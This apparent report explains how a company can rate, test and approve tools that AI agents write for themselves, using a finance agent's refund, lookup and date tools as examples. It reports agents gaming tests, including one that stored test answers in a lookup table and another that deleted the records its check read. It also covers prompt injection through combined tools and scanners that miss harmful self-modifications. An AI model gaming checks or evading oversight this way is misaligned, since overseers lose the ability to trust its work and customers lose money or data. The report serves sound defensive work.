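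The exception for trusted servers doesn't work well for tools that an agent has written. The finance company would probably run such a tool on its own server, which it trusts, but the agent would still have written the annotations. The company could fill in the annotations itself, based on the permissions it has granted. It could then use them for routine decisions like when to show a confirmation prompt, though the permissions would still provide the protection.

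### Estimating the loss from the refund tool

For a tool that moves money, a rough estimate needs only one line:

loss = value per call × calls per hour × hours until stopped × share that cannot be recovered

Suppose the average refund is $40 and the tool can issue 600 an hour. Staff would need two hours to notice a fault and stop it, and the company would recover half the money. The estimated loss is $40 × 600 × 2 × 0.5 = $24,000.

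In this calculation, each refund counts as one call, even though the agent can submit several hundred orders in a single request. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how often clients call their tools, but a limit on requests would barely slow a tool that accepts a long list in each one.

The hardest part to estimate is usually how many hours the tool will run before someone stops it. Two hours may be a fair estimate on a weekday morning. If the fault began at six on a Friday evening and nobody looked until eight on Monday morning, the tool could run for 62 hours and lose $744,000, provided there were enough orders to refund. The rater should use a bad but credible case like this one.

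Now suppose the company sets a hard cap of 50 refunds, after which the tool stops until a person resets it. The estimated loss falls to $40 × 50 × 0.5 = $1,000. The tool's speed and the time it takes someone to notice no longer affect the estimate, so it is the same for a weekend as for a weekday morning.

This $1,000 cap would reduce losses more than most reviews could. If every faulty version of the tool would otherwise lose the full $24,000, reviewers would have to catch 23 out of every 24 to bring the average loss down to $1,000. The cap also limits losses from faults that nobody thought to look for. Review is still worthwhile because it reduces how often faults get through. With the cap in place, catching just half the faulty versions would bring the average loss down to $500.

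The cap makes the tool less convenient. A billing fault affecting 300 customers would take six batches, and a person would have to release five of them. That extra work seems reasonable for a job that comes up a few times a year, and each pause gives someone a chance to check the previous batch.

### Making a limit hold

A cap on the number of refunds won't help much if the amounts are wrong. If the script misplaced a decimal point and paid $4,000 instead of $40, the company would lose $100,000 on 50 refunds, even after recovering some of the money. It should also cap the total amount refunded, at $2,000 in this example, and refuse any refund larger than the original charge.

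The cap should be in the payment service, because a later version of the script could remove a limit that exists only in its code. It should also cover all the agent's refunds together, because the finance agent still has its original tool for refunding single orders and could switch to it after reaching the bulk tool's cap. If the cap resets automatically every night, the company could lose another $1,000 each day until someone notices.

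Chen and colleagues describe a similar idea in a model by Zhang and Zhang. The model specifies which changes to an agent or its surroundings an old permission remains valid after, and separately sets a fixed limit on what the permission can ever allow. In the finance company, the payment cap would be that limit. The company might still withdraw permission after a major change to the agent, even if every refund stayed under the cap.

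Other limits also reduce the damage a tool can do. The date converter only needs to take in text and return text, so it can run in a sandbox with no network or file access. The lookup can use its own database account, limited to a few fields for one customer. An email tool can restrict recipients to the address already on the customer's record. The company should rate a tool based only on the limits that will be in force when it goes live, not those planned for later.

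### Privacy and silent errors

The money formula gives the customer lookup a loss of zero because the tool makes no payments, so counting the people affected is more useful. If the lookup returns one record per call and runs 600 times an hour, it could expose 1,200 customers in two hours, and the share that cannot be recovered is 100%.

Two hours is probably too optimistic here, because wrong refunds appear in the accounts but reading a record changes nothing that staff would notice in their normal work. Over the same 62-hour weekend, the lookup could fetch 37,200 records, which might be the entire customer base. The company could count the cost of notifying customers and any fines, but that would leave out the harm to customers, which would be much of the damage. The type of data also matters, since a leaked order number is usually a nuisance but leaked bank details can lead to fraud.

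Restricting the lookup to customers with open billing queries greatly reduces the number of people the tool can expose. If 30 queries are open during those two hours, it can expose at most 30 people. Removing bank details from the results reduces the harm to each of them.

The date converter can't leak or spend anything if it runs in a sandbox, so the main danger is that other software will rely on a wrong answer. Suppose it reads American dates in the British order, with the day first. It can't read 221 of the 365 dates in a year, such as 03/25/2026, because there is no month numbered above 12. Another 12, such as 04/04, are the same in either order, and the remaining 132 turn into valid but wrong dates.

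Making the converter stop with an error when it meets an impossible date is therefore an easy way to find the fault sooner. If the dates are spread evenly through the year, there is only about a 1% chance that five American invoices would go through without an error. If the converter instead swaps the numbers and tries again, it gets the impossible dates right by guessing but gives no warning about the 132 dates it gets wrong.

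The damage also depends on how the dates are used. Staff can correct a wrong date in a report, but the agent might also use the converter to check whether an order is within a 30-day refund period. The converter would change an order's date from March 4 to April 3. On April 20 the agent would treat the 47-day-old order as 17 days old and use another tool to pay a refund it should have refused.

Rated separately from the other tools, the three proposals come out like this:

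| Tool | As proposed | Limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date converter | Low, or medium if payments depend on its dates | Sandbox, an error for impossible dates, a person's check before any payment that relies on a date | Low |
| Customer lookup | High | Read-only account, open queries only, no bank details | Medium |
| Bulk refund tool | High | 50 refunds and $2,000 in total, enforced by the payment service | Medium |

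### Why a new tool must be rated with the old ones

Two tools can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send emails can email one customer's details to another. It would have no direct way to leak the records if it couldn't send anything, and little to leak if it had no private information.

The Model Context Protocol post uses a well-known warning from the programmer Simon Willison about the "lethal trifecta", his name for the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and a way to send information out. With all three in place, a single successful prompt injection could make the agent find private data and send it out. The post concludes that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on what else the agent can use in the same session.

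The finance agent already reads supplier invoices and customer emails, which outsiders write, and it can draft replies. Adding the lookup gives it access to a large store of private data. If staff read every draft before sending it, they may catch a leak. If the company later lets the agent send replies itself, the agent will be able to read outsiders' text, access private data and send messages without review, even though nobody has changed the lookup. The same combination results whichever tool is approved first, so the company has to compare each new tool with everything the agent already has.

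*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) examines sequences of calls that are each permitted but together do more than any of the separate policies was meant to allow. This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. An agent that confuses two customers with the same name could cause the same leak as one following a hidden instruction.

### What checks on combinations can catch

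Wang and colleagues measured how often risky combinations arise in public skills. They listed ten combinations of abilities that a cautious policy would forbid, such as reading files and contacting the network, or using credentials and contacting the network. Of the 1,520 skills they examined, 651 had none of these combinations on their own. Among the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills, 22% had at least one forbidden combination.

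Most of those matches were false alarms. One person checked a sample of 200, and the results implied that about 18% of all matches were real risks, with a plausible range of 11% to 27%. The most common match, reading files and contacting the network, was valid in 2 of 20 cases. The reviewer had already seen the verdicts of two AI models, which may have influenced the result. But checking each skill separately would have missed all of the real risks, because every skill in the sample had passed that check.

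Wang and colleagues also propose a check that runs when someone installs a new skill. It adds the new skill's abilities to those of the skills already installed and looks for forbidden combinations that weren't there before. It blocks the most serious combinations and warns about the rest. The check takes less than a thousandth of a second.

This check can miss risks when an agent already has many tools. Once the installed skills include a forbidden combination, another skill that creates the same combination triggers no new warning. If the finance agent could already read files and contact the network, the check might not flag a tool that opened the whole customer database. A slower version compares the new skill with each existing one and reports every risky pair, which would suit a company that reviews proposals individually. Neither version accounts for the amount or sensitivity of the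 data, so the rater still has to.

A more detailed check follows what skills pass to one another. In *ColluSkill*, Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a scanner called ChainGuard that reads a candidate skill together with all those already installed. It looks for cases where one skill uses a file or other result that another produces, and judges whether the combined steps would do something harmful. In a test on 200 harmful sequences, each divided among three skills, ChainGuard missed 69.0% when it examined each skill alone and 22.5% when it included the installed skills. It let 99.5% of harmless workflows through with the installed skills included, compared with 99.7% when it examined each skill alone.

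That is a large improvement for very few extra false alarms, though more than one in five harmful sequences still got past the scanner. The same team designed both the scanner and the sequences, so it could perform quite differently on other cases. Chen and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to govern reusable procedures only as separate packages, but note that it doesn't involve skills an agent learned for itself. An agent's own proposals might combine badly by accident more often than by design, and neither experiment measured that.

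A company that finds a risky combination can still accept the new tool. It could give the lookup to a separate agent that can't send messages, or require a person to approve any email written after a lookup. The Model Context Protocol post quotes a reader's suggestion for a more selective rule. Once an agent has read outside content, the software would block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. A finance agent reads outside content in nearly every task, so this rule would probably require approval for most of its emails.

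The company shouldn't lower a tool's rating just because it expects the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked nine models to download and run an unknown program. Some models complied in every trial, while others almost always refused. A rating based on expected refusals could therefore become wrong once the company changed models.

### A wider audience raises the rating

Sharing a tool increases the damage it could do, even if its code stays the same. More people and agents will use it, and each may have other tools that are harmful in combination with it. If five finance agents used the bulk refund tool without a cap, each at 600 refunds an hour, the estimated two-hour loss would rise from $24,000 to $120,000. Capping each agent at 50 refunds would still allow a loss of $5,000, while a single cap of 50 shared by all five would limit it to $1,000.

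Google treats sharing a skill as a separate decision in Gemini Enterprise, its AI assistant for workplaces. According to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*, the skills feature is off until an administrator enables it. People can then write skills for their own use. If an administrator also turns on sharing, each request to share a skill needs an administrator's approval unless the organisation has switched that requirement off. The administrator chooses which users get the skill, so it doesn't have to go to the whole company.

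These controls are for skills that people write, but they would suit an agent's proposals too. The finance company could rate the lookup for one agent and rate it again if the sales team asked for access. The number of users shouldn't be the only reason for a review, though, since a refund tool can lose a lot of money with just one.

An administrator can also suspend a Gemini Enterprise skill, which stops everyone from using it while its owner updates and tests it. Stopping a shared tool everywhere at once lowers the loss estimate by reducing the number of hours before the tool is stopped. Otherwise, the company would have to remove the tool from each agent separately, and any agent it missed could keep issuing refunds.

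## Testing a proposed tool, and what passing tests miss

Once the company has rated a tool's blast radius, it needs to know how likely the tool is to go wrong. The agent has usually tested the tool before proposing it and can list the tests that passed, but these may prove very little. The agent probably tried the tool on the task it was already doing, and it decided for itself what counted as a correct answer.

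### EvolveTool-Bench

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) introduces EvolveTool-Bench, a benchmark that examines the tools agents leave behind after finishing their tasks. Each session is a fixed series of 11 tasks. Three warm-up tasks use tools the agent already has, and the next two need something those tools can't do, which gives the agent a reason to write a new one. Two similar tasks then give it a chance to reuse the new tool. The session ends with a task that combines several tools, a return to an earlier job, and two tasks with awkward or malformed input.

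The benchmark has nine sessions, but Kaliyev and Maryanskyy left one out because its answer checks weren't finished. The other eight involve decoding data in unusual file formats and numerical work such as fitting curves. The results include only the 51 tasks whose answers a program could check reliably. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and went through every session three times under each of five procedures, two of which produced no code.

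| Procedure | Tasks completed | Tools kept | Tools with no correct answers on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original tools | 33.7% | 0 | – |
| Save written hints instead of code | 33.2% | 0 | – |
| Write a tool in one attempt | 35.8% | 119 | 119 |
| Write a tool, then diagnose and rewrite it | 29.2% | 19 | 19 |
| Decide whether a tool is needed, then write it | 28.7% | 84 | 77 |

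The differences in completed tasks are small enough to be due to chance. The first run hadn't saved the tools' code, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran the three tool-writing procedures again to collect it, and completion rates were similar. They then tested each saved tool on the capability it was built for, using inputs the agent had never seen. Most tools were tested on about 11 inputs, roughly half of them ordinary and half awkward. Of the 222 tools, 215 scored zero for correctness.

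The hidden tests could be passed. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote their own version of each tool, and these versions got full marks on all 16 sets of tests. Doing so exposed two test items that no tool could have passed, but fixing them didn't change any agent-written tool's score. The agent also sometimes wrote a good tool. Its tool for checking records against a set of rules got full marks in all three repeats.

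### Why so many tools scored zero

During a session, the benchmark checked the answer to each task but not the tool itself, so a tool had to be right only once, on the input the agent was looking at while writing it. In one session, the agent wrote a decoder that got all 12 hidden inputs wrong. Nothing in the session suggested a fault. The agent passed half of its checkable tasks, and the only time it reused an existing tool, the task succeeded.

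A larger Claude model, Sonnet, had the same problem in a separate trial. Its agent wrote a decoder for the same format and some tests for it, and the decoder passed half of them. The agent completed 95% of the session's tasks, but the decoder scored zero on the hidden tests.

The faults were also hard to see because the tools often returned a wrong answer instead of crashing. Several of the tools printed in the paper catch any error and return an empty value, the number -1 or a line of text. A date converter written this way could put blank dates into the accounts without alerting anyone.

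Some of the tools that scored zero for correctness may have worked but done only part of the job. Sonnet's examples include short checksum and hash functions that scored full marks for code quality and zero for correctness. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested each tool on the capability its task called for, so a function that did one step correctly could still fail every test. If many of the 215 tools were partial ones like this, the number of zeros overstates how many were faulty.

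There are other reasons not to treat 97% as the fault rate for proposals in general. The main result comes from one small model, and a handful of hidden inputs can't measure a tool's reliability precisely. The tasks were synthetic, and the three repeats add little because most sessions turned out much the same each time. The procedures were also adaptations, and the diagnose-and-rewrite method lacked the reference tests that its original version used. Some of Sonnet's tools passed half of their hidden tests, and a stronger model would probably do better still. The study is still good evidence that completing one task with a tool is a weak sign that the tool will work on the next.

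### When the agent writes the tests too

Suppose the finance agent always reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April. It writes a converter that does the same, then a test that expects 3 April. The test passes, and so would any similar tests the agent added.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write programs for standard coding problems, and kept programs with faults that were fairly hard to find. The same model then wrote tests for its program. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description in a fresh conversation caught 25%. Showing the model both the description and the code was little better than showing it the code alone, which suggests that the model mostly follows the code once it has seen it. Asking for step-by-step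 reasoning didn't solve the problem.

Test coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It was around 97% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out that tests can run every line without checking anything meaningful about the result. A reviewer shouldn't take "100% coverage" on a proposal as evidence that the tool is correct.

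Other 2026 results are similarly poor. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour, but the corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults.

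By contrast, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real bugs, compared with 17.2% for the existing human-written tests. But the models had information about each bug, which nobody has for a new tool. Models may be able to write good tests when they know what to look for, so a company could give the test writer a list of faults found in earlier tools.

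### Mocks and missing refusals

A test of the bulk refund tool shouldn't send real money, so the agent will probably use a mock, a stand-in for the payment service that returns a prepared reply. If the mock always returns "refunded", a tool that submits the same order twice will pass the test and then pay the customer twice in production.

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1.2 million changes made to software projects in 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The study did not measure how many faults the mocks hid, and a mock is often a sensible choice. But Hora and Robbes warn that a passing test gives assurance only if the mock behaves like the real service, and it can stop doing so when the service changes.

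Tests can also miss a fault when they check only that a tool does its job, and not that it refuses to do things it shouldn't. A clear documented case is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that turns C code into something a computer can run. Claude wrote it under continuous human supervision, and it passed a well-known set of more than 900 test programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran 299 further tests on it, and it passed 83.3%. It did well on valid programs but accepted invalid ones that it should have rejected, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The original tests missed this because they contained only valid programs.

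The missing tests for the refund tool would use orders it must not refund, such as one that staff have already refunded or one where the customer really did buy the same thing twice. Chen and colleagues make the general point that passing a system's checks shows only that the requirements those checks represent have been met, and those requirements may leave out some of what users need.

### Production differs from the test

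In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for harm that arises when an agent's changes to itself go in an unintended direction. One of their agents wrote a tool that removed personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can help identify a patient. The tool could have passed every test on customer data and still had this flaw.

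Shao and colleagues measured how common such problems were by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a tool, and the second put the agent in a situation where a security flaw would matter. Another AI model judged that agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, averaged over eight models. The tool itself was flawed in slightly over half of these unsafe cases. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new situation required, a problem that testing the tool alone wouldn't find.

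The load on a tool can also differ between testing and actual use. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster by itself but brought no gain as part of a full workload. Similarly, a refund tool that handles ten orders in a test might run out of time on 300, leaving some customers refunded and others not.

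Permissions also often differ between testing and real use. If the finance company tests the customer lookup with an account that contains ten invented customers, it won't learn what the tool can reach in the real database. A test account can also have more access than the real one, so a tool that works in testing may fail in use.

### Tools built to pass the test

An agent that revises its work until the tests pass may produce something that does little beyond passing them. SpecBench measures this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. The agent gets a written specification and can run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then use the same features together, as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones, especially on larger tasks and with weaker models.

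The most extreme case was another C compiler. The agent worked out the correct output for each visible test program and stored the answers in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the system chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

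Deliberate cheating like this was rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show that a model was gaming the tests. The company should keep the tool out of use either way, but it shouldn't accuse the agent of cheating based on those results alone.

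Hiding the tests doesn't fully solve the problem. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One agent's task was to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. Against its instructions, it removed the records that the check relied on, and so got a high score without fixing the problem. The agent couldn't see the checking code, but it could change what that code read. The finance company should therefore collect its evidence from systems the agent can't edit, such as the payment service's own log.

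The target can also be wrong. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that learned from its past ratings. It behaved well until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, which led it to favour refunds. If that agent proposed a refund skill and the company tested the skill on customer satisfaction, it would probably pass.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated test results with the judgement of software maintainers. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The estimate allows for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Some objections concerned style, but others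 were that the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what they can do.

### Six checks that add more evidence

A company can close many of these gaps with checks that don't rely on the agent's view of its own tool. The table below shows six such checks and what each might involve for the finance agent's proposals. None of the products described so far documents all six, though several use one or two.

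| Check | Date converter | Customer lookup | Bulk refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Dates from each supplier's country | Two customers with the same name | A customer who bought the same item twice |
| Generated edge cases | Every date in ten years | Missing and malformed customer numbers | Empty lists, repeated orders, zero amounts |
| Deliberately broken versions | Day and month swapped | Returns the next customer's record | Ignores the original charge |
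| Side-effect checks | Any use of files or the network | Any write, or any extra record read | Payments and emails on a practice system |
| Replay of production inputs | Last year's invoices | Past billing queries | Past refund requests, with payments off |
| Paired comparison | The code the agent used before | Staff looking up the same records | The single-refund tool on the same orders |

**Held-out tests** show whether the tool works on cases the agent didn't have in mind. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest writing them from the tool's stated purpose, without looking at the code. A separate model can draft the tests, but *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that writing a correct specification still needs a person. Giving the agent more visible tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap between scores on visible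 and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on one task and rose by 25 points on another.

The main drawback is the time it takes to write the tests and check that they are fair. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. An agent that keeps submitting versions until one passes may eventually pass by luck, even if it never sees the questions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites experiments in which false promotions, or changes wrongly accepted as improvements, reached 20.7% under existing methods and fell to zero under a method that limited the effect of reusing tests. The paper's own audit of 90 studies of self-improving AI found that only 60% reported results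 on tasks that the system hadn't used to choose between versions.

**Generated edge cases** let a company test a tool on thousands of dates or order lists in seconds, but it is hard to know the right answer to each one. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites work in which 34% to 62% of model-written tests were invalid. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by checking rules that must always hold, such as that total refunds never exceed total charges. Someone has to think of the rules, and some faults won't break any of them. No number of generated dates would reveal that 03/04/2026 means March 4 on an American invoice, because the date format depends on the supplier.

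**Mutation testing** checks whether the tests can catch faults. Engineers make copies of the tool, put a different fault in each, and run the tests on every copy. If the tests pass a refund script that pays the first order twice, they would also miss that fault in a real proposal. The share of broken copies that the tests catch roughly estimates the share of real faults they would catch, at least of the same kinds. Running 300 tests on 20 broken copies takes 6,000 runs, which is trivial for a date converter but expensive for a skill, because a model has to carry out the instructions on each run. Someone also has to look at the copies that pass, because some edits don't change the tool's behaviour.

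**Side-effect checks** cover what the tool did as well as what it returned. The company runs the tool in a sandbox with practice versions of the services it uses, and records every file, network address, database row, message and payment it touches. A customer lookup that returns the right record but reads fifty others should fail. This is the best answer to the problem with mocks, provided the practice payment service keeps balances and refuses what the real one would refuse. Building such a service is a lot of work, and someone has to keep it up to date. The check can also miss behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. Shao and colleagues note that malicious code may stay dormant until a particular input triggers it.

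**Replaying recorded production inputs** tests a tool on the untidy data that test writers don't think of. Amazon did something like this when it tested its agent's tools on 1,500 historical alarms. For the refund tool, the company could run last year's requests with payments turned off and compare the results with what staff decided. It could also send the requests at the rate of its busiest day to test how the tool handles the load. The company has to protect or disguise the records because they contain personal information, and the staff's past decisions will include some mistakes. Replay also can't cover kinds of cases that haven't happened yet, such as the first American supplier.

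**Paired comparison** runs the proposed and current versions on the same cases, as Hermiq does for its skills. Unlike a pass mark, this shows whether a change improves or worsens the results. For a plain function, one run of each version is enough. For anything that involves a model's judgement, the same version can score differently between runs. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged agent repeatedly on 40 test tasks, and its score varied by 5 to 12.5 percentage points. A new skill that scored 10 points higher in one run might therefore be no better. The company would have to run the current version several times to learn how much its score varies, then run the new version as many times, which multiplies the cost of testing.

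In the same study, most of the methods for improving an agent's instructions beat this normal variation with one model, but the pattern didn't hold for two others. A skill that passed its comparison may therefore need another comparison when the company switches the model that follows it.

The date converter needs most of these checks, but they take almost no effort. The refund tool needs all six, and the practice payment service could easily take longer to build than the tool did. That effort makes more sense if the company expects several proposals that involve payments, since it can reuse the service for each one.

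### Security scanning

Security scanners check a tool's code and text for dangerous patterns. They are fast and inexpensive to run and can find problems that ordinary tests don't cover, but they can't detect whether a refund script pays the right customers.

Scanners can also miss much of what they are meant to catch. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 40 harmful changes on Hermes, using the route by which the agent modifies itself. The security scanner stopped 1 of them. They conclude that having a scanner doesn't guarantee adequate coverage of that route. The test covered one product and used changes designed to cause harm, so the figure doesn't show how scanners perform on accidental faults. A company could check its scanner's coverage by sending harmless marked samples along every route a proposal can take and seeing which the scanner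 reports.

A separate model can act as a more flexible scanner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, had agents write tools to block unsafe actions. On average, more than 20% of the new tools contained security weaknesses. An independent AI auditor then inspected the tools and sent unsafe ones back for repair. In the worst group with published before-and-after figures, the share of tools with weaknesses fell from 44.78% to 8.20%. An AI model also judged which tools were weak, so any weaknesses that both it and the auditor missed would make the improvement look larger than it was.

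The company's instructions strongly affect how often such a reviewer refuses malicious code. Shao and colleagues gave agents popular software projects with malicious code hidden inside and asked them to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. Adding an instruction to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%, but it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

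### What 300 passes prove

Suppose the date converter handles 300 invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the converter fails on no more than about 1% of inputs like these. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit.

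| Trials with no failures | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows the typical number of hidden inputs for a tool in EvolveTool-Bench, which is 11. That was enough to expose tools that got everything wrong, but a tool that passed all 11 could still fail on nearly a quarter of the inputs it receives in use.

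Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the tool. At that rate, a tool that issues 600 refunds an hour could make six wrong payments in that time, so it would need many more trials or a cap on what it can pay.

The calculation also depends on the 300 invoices being representative of those the converter will process. If they all came from British and German suppliers, the test would not show how the converter handles American invoices. On those, a converter that puts the day first would fail on 353 of the 365 dates in a year. If a tenth of the company's invoices came from American suppliers, the overall failure rate would be nearly 10%, about ten times the calculated limit. Testing another 3,000 European invoices would lower that limit without making it more accurate.

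The trials also have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred invoices from one supplier that always uses the same layout are closer to one trial than to 300. If the converter fails on one invoice and the agent fixes the fault, the new version needs a fresh set of invoices, because the agent may have fitted the fix to that invoice.

### How many faulty tools get through

A different calculation estimates the share of passing tools that are faulty. Suppose agents propose 1,000 tools and 20% of them, or 200, are faulty. If the tests catch 80% of the faulty tools, 40 get through. If all 800 sound tools also pass, 40 of the 840 passing tools are faulty, or about 5%.

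If the tests catch only 20% of the faulty tools, 160 get through. About 17% of the 960 tools that pass are then faulty, which is barely better than the 20% the company started with.

The lower catch rate is closer to the published results for model-written tests. If Konstantinou and colleagues' figures are used as catch rates, 17.7% of tools that pass tests written after the code would be faulty, compared with 15.8% for tests written from the description alone. Writing the tests separately is worthwhile, but it won't reduce the share of faulty tools to 5% without other checks. These percentages may be too high for everyday proposals, because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the faults that were easiest to find.

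The share of passing tools that are faulty also depends on how many proposals were faulty before testing. If half of 1,000 proposals were faulty, tests that caught 80% of the faulty ones would let through 100 faulty tools and 500 sound ones. About 17% of the passing tools would be faulty, the same share as with much weaker tests and better proposals. A company therefore needs to estimate both the tests' catch rate and the share of proposals that are faulty. It can use the broken copies to estimate the catch rate. To estimate the share of faulty proposals, people could closely examine a random sample from before testing, including some that look too simple to need it.

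## Setting the threshold for automatic approval

The company now needs a rule that uses each proposal's blast radius rating and test results to decide who, if anyone, reviews the tool before it goes live. Several organisations have published parts of such a rule. The table below combines their ideas with design reasoning and isn't any organisation's documented practice.

### A decision table

| Blast radius | Strong test evidence | Weak test evidence | No test evidence |
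|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Automatic approval | Automated reviewer | One human reviewer |
| Medium | Automated reviewer | One human reviewer | Several human reviewers |
| High | Several human reviewers | Several human reviewers | No review until someone has tested it |

The evidence for a tool is strong if the tool has passed held-out tests and all other relevant checks, and weak if it has passed only tests that the proposing agent wrote. A tool that fails its tests goes back to the agent without taking up a reviewer's time. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that can approve a proposal, refuse it or pass it to a person.

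The date converter goes live automatically because it runs in a sandbox and did well on held-out tests. The bulk refund tool rates medium with its cap, so an automated reviewer can handle it if the evidence is strong, but a person decides if the agent wrote all the tests. Without the cap, the tool needs several human reviewers, however strong the evidence. They should have different expertise, so that an engineer can check the script, for example, and a finance manager can judge whether it picks the right customers.

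No tool in the high row gets automatic approval, because good tests make a fault less likely but don't limit the damage one fault can do.

*Knowledge Activation* (2026), a framework for skills in software development, bases a skill's independence on how many automatic checks cover it, what it has permission to do and how well it has performed. A skill with no automatic checks needs full human oversight. A new tool has no past performance, so the company has to make the first decision about it without that input.

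### AWS's three tiers and Zep's more permissive rule

Amazon's cloud business sorts changes to agents by type. In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, the tiers are:

| Tier | Changes | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated checks only |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, changes to prompt structure, model parameters | Automated checks and peer review |
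| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changes to guardrails | Automated checks and several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner |

Under these tiers, a colleague would have to review every new tool, including the date converter. The bulk refund tool could go in either of the upper tiers, depending on whether paying many people at once counts as a new category for an agent that already pays them one at a time. The AWS guidance covers changes to agents in general, so it doesn't discuss tools that an agent proposes for itself. It warns against requiring human sign-off for everything, because people then look for ways around the process.

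Zep, a company that sells memory systems for agents, takes a more permissive approach. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes its service, which writes skills from records of tasks that agents have completed. By default, a skill that passes a set of checks goes into use with no person involved. The checks cover whether something other than the agent confirmed that the task succeeded, whether the skill conflicts with existing ones, and whether it contains private data or planted instructions. A skill can qualify based on one successful task.

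Zep's customers can make the rule stricter by requiring a person to approve every skill, or only skills that use certain tools, and by limiting automatic approval to certain kinds of task. The approver must be a logged-in human, because Zep doesn't accept approvals from an API credential, the kind of key software uses to identify itself.

Chalef and colleagues chose automatic approval as the default so that a new skill could help on the very next task. They rely partly on later results to limit the risk. When an agent searches for a skill, Zep ranks each one using this weight:

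weight = (k × n/(n + 1) + successes) / (k + uses)

Here n is the number of separate tasks that support the skill, the constant k sets how much that early support counts, and only uses with a confirmed outcome are included. A skill learned from one task starts with a weight of 0.5. If k is 4, three confirmed failures lower the weight to 0.29, which makes agents less likely to find the skill.

That safeguard is reasonable for a skill that wastes a few minutes when it fails, but with a refund skill, each of the three failures could be a batch of wrong payments. Zep also doesn't run a new skill before approving it, though customers can require tests that they run themselves. Its default therefore depends heavily on one good result, which EvolveTool-Bench found to be weak evidence that a tool will work again.

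In Zep's own experiments, automatically approved skills raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on tasks that a stronger model had already attempted. This supports the argument that waiting has a downside. None of the six research questions was about comparing automatic with manual approval, so the results don't show how many bad skills a person would have stopped.

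The main difference between AWS and Zep is that AWS has a colleague review ordinary new tools that nobody has singled out, while Zep lets them through without review. Which approach is better depends on how much effort the review takes and what problems it is likely to prevent.

### When human review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a tool is faulty after testing, c the share of such faults that a reviewer catches, L the average loss from a fault and R the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays R and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, because some faults get past the reviewer. Review is cheaper when R + p(1 − c)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

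chance of a fault × share of faults caught × loss > cost of review

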